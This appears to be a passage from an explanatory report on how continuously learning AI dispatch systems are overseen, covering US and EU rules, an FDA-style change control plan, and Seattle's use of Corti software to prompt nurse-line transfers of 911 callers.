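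With quarterly releases, managers can brief dispatchers on how each new version behaves, for example that it holds back ambulances in the east more often than the last one. That briefing stays accurate until the next release, whereas a briefing on a continuous learner may be out of date within days. A dispatcher who gets unusual advice then can't easily tell whether the policy has adapted to a road closure or to a faulty data feed. The software could help by showing where its current advice differs from that of the last assessed version.

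A dispatch system that keeps learning also needs two separate controls, one that stops it learning and one that stops it dispatching. Stopping only the learning would leave any existing mistakes in the policy, so the service would also need a saved earlier version or a fallback rule.

Dispatchers see one decision at a time, so someone other than the dispatcher on shift has to watch for gradual changes, such as a district losing its ambulances.

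### What do US rules and guidance cover?

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, provide human oversight and keep monitoring them. The monitoring should be able to detect changes to a system after deployment, but the memorandum sets no separate procedure for systems that keep learning.

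It could apply to a dispatch centre that a federal agency runs in a national park, but it does not bind a county's 911 centre, even if the county buys the same software.

Guidance for local centres is voluntary and fairly general. CISA advises them to write an AI implementation plan, list the data they hold and how staff use them, and include AI in the risk assessments for keeping the centre running. It also recommends encryption and limits on access to data. These measures would help protect a learning system from tampering, but the advice does not cover when to retest an updated model.

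*Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, presents learning while in use as an advantage. It tells centres that AI can "continuously adapt and improve" by analysing past calls and their outcomes, but gives no safeguards for this and does not mention that adaptation can also make a system worse.

US regulators have dealt with the problem in more detail for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. In guidance from 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Plans can include changes that software makes automatically.

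The FDA scheme does not cover ambulance dispatch, but a service could borrow its structure:

| Part of the plan | Policy retrained every quarter | Policy that learns after every call |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New network weights, fitted to newer calls and travel times | Estimates may move up to 3 minutes from the assessed version |
| How to make and test them | Replay, a second twin and shadow mode before each release | Automatic checks on every record, and a full test of a saved copy each week |
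| Main risk to assess | The policy responds late to a change in the city | The policy learns from bad data before the weekly test |

The weekly test would examine a version that had already dispatched ambulances, whereas the quarterly tests would take place before a new version handled any calls. The FDA also reviews a manufacturer's plan, but under the EU's Article 43 procedure, the provider of a dispatch system assesses its own plan.

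### An unheeded warning in Seattle

In 2019 a City of Seattle technology officer warned the fire department in a memo that using AI on medical 911 calls posed equity risks. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the memo raised possible bias related to accents, disabilities and race. The officer recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public. Those recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a Seattle Times investigation republished by The Daily Chronicle.

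Seattle's use of software from the Danish company Corti shows how a city oversaw AI on live emergency calls, although the software analyses calls rather than choosing ambulances and so isn't an example of reinforcement-learning dispatch. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, describes how its role grew. Under an agreement signed in 2019, the software trained on actual 911 calls. The city first used it to check the quality of completed calls. In December 2023, the city began using live prompts, which suggest that dispatchers transfer certain callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away.

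Mistakenly transferring a caller to Seattle's nurse line can have serious consequences. The city's usual standards for ambulance response times do not apply to the line, and some callers may wait hours for an ambulance. In 2022, before the live prompts began, one caller sent to the line waited more than ten hours, never received care and was later found dead.

Dispatchers have the final say and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. This gives them a chance to stop individual mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the tool works well overall, and the department had no figures on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. Its medical director had credited the technology with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, but the department later corrected the figure to 32%. The director had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but they did not.

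The city was not tracking how long transferred callers waited for ambulances. At a council discussion reported in September 2026, the fire chief again stressed that dispatchers make the decision but acknowledged a gap in oversight (KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026)).

Such a gap can also corrupt the training data of a system that learns from its own service's records. Suppose a tool suggests 100 transfers and five of those patients urgently need an ambulance. If the log records only that each transfer happened, a developer could train the next version on all 100 as correct decisions. Beekman does not report how Corti labels transferred calls or how often it updates the live tool, so this may not have happened in Seattle.

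Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool like Seattle's would be high-risk. One of their examples is an assistant that listens to emergency calls and compares them with past ones to help call-takers judge severity. Software that only transcribes calls would not be on the list of high-risk uses.

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires the city to review certain technologies that observe or analyse people. When Beekman reported on the call tool in June 2026, the city had not reviewed it under that ordinance, and callers did not know that AI was listening. The fire department has since published an assessment of another Corti product, which transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. According to the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews tell patients about the transcription beforehand where possible, patients can refuse it, and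 Corti does not train on the data. EMS1 reports that the fire department's failure to act on the 2019 warning has led experts to call for suspending the call tool until a public evaluation is complete.
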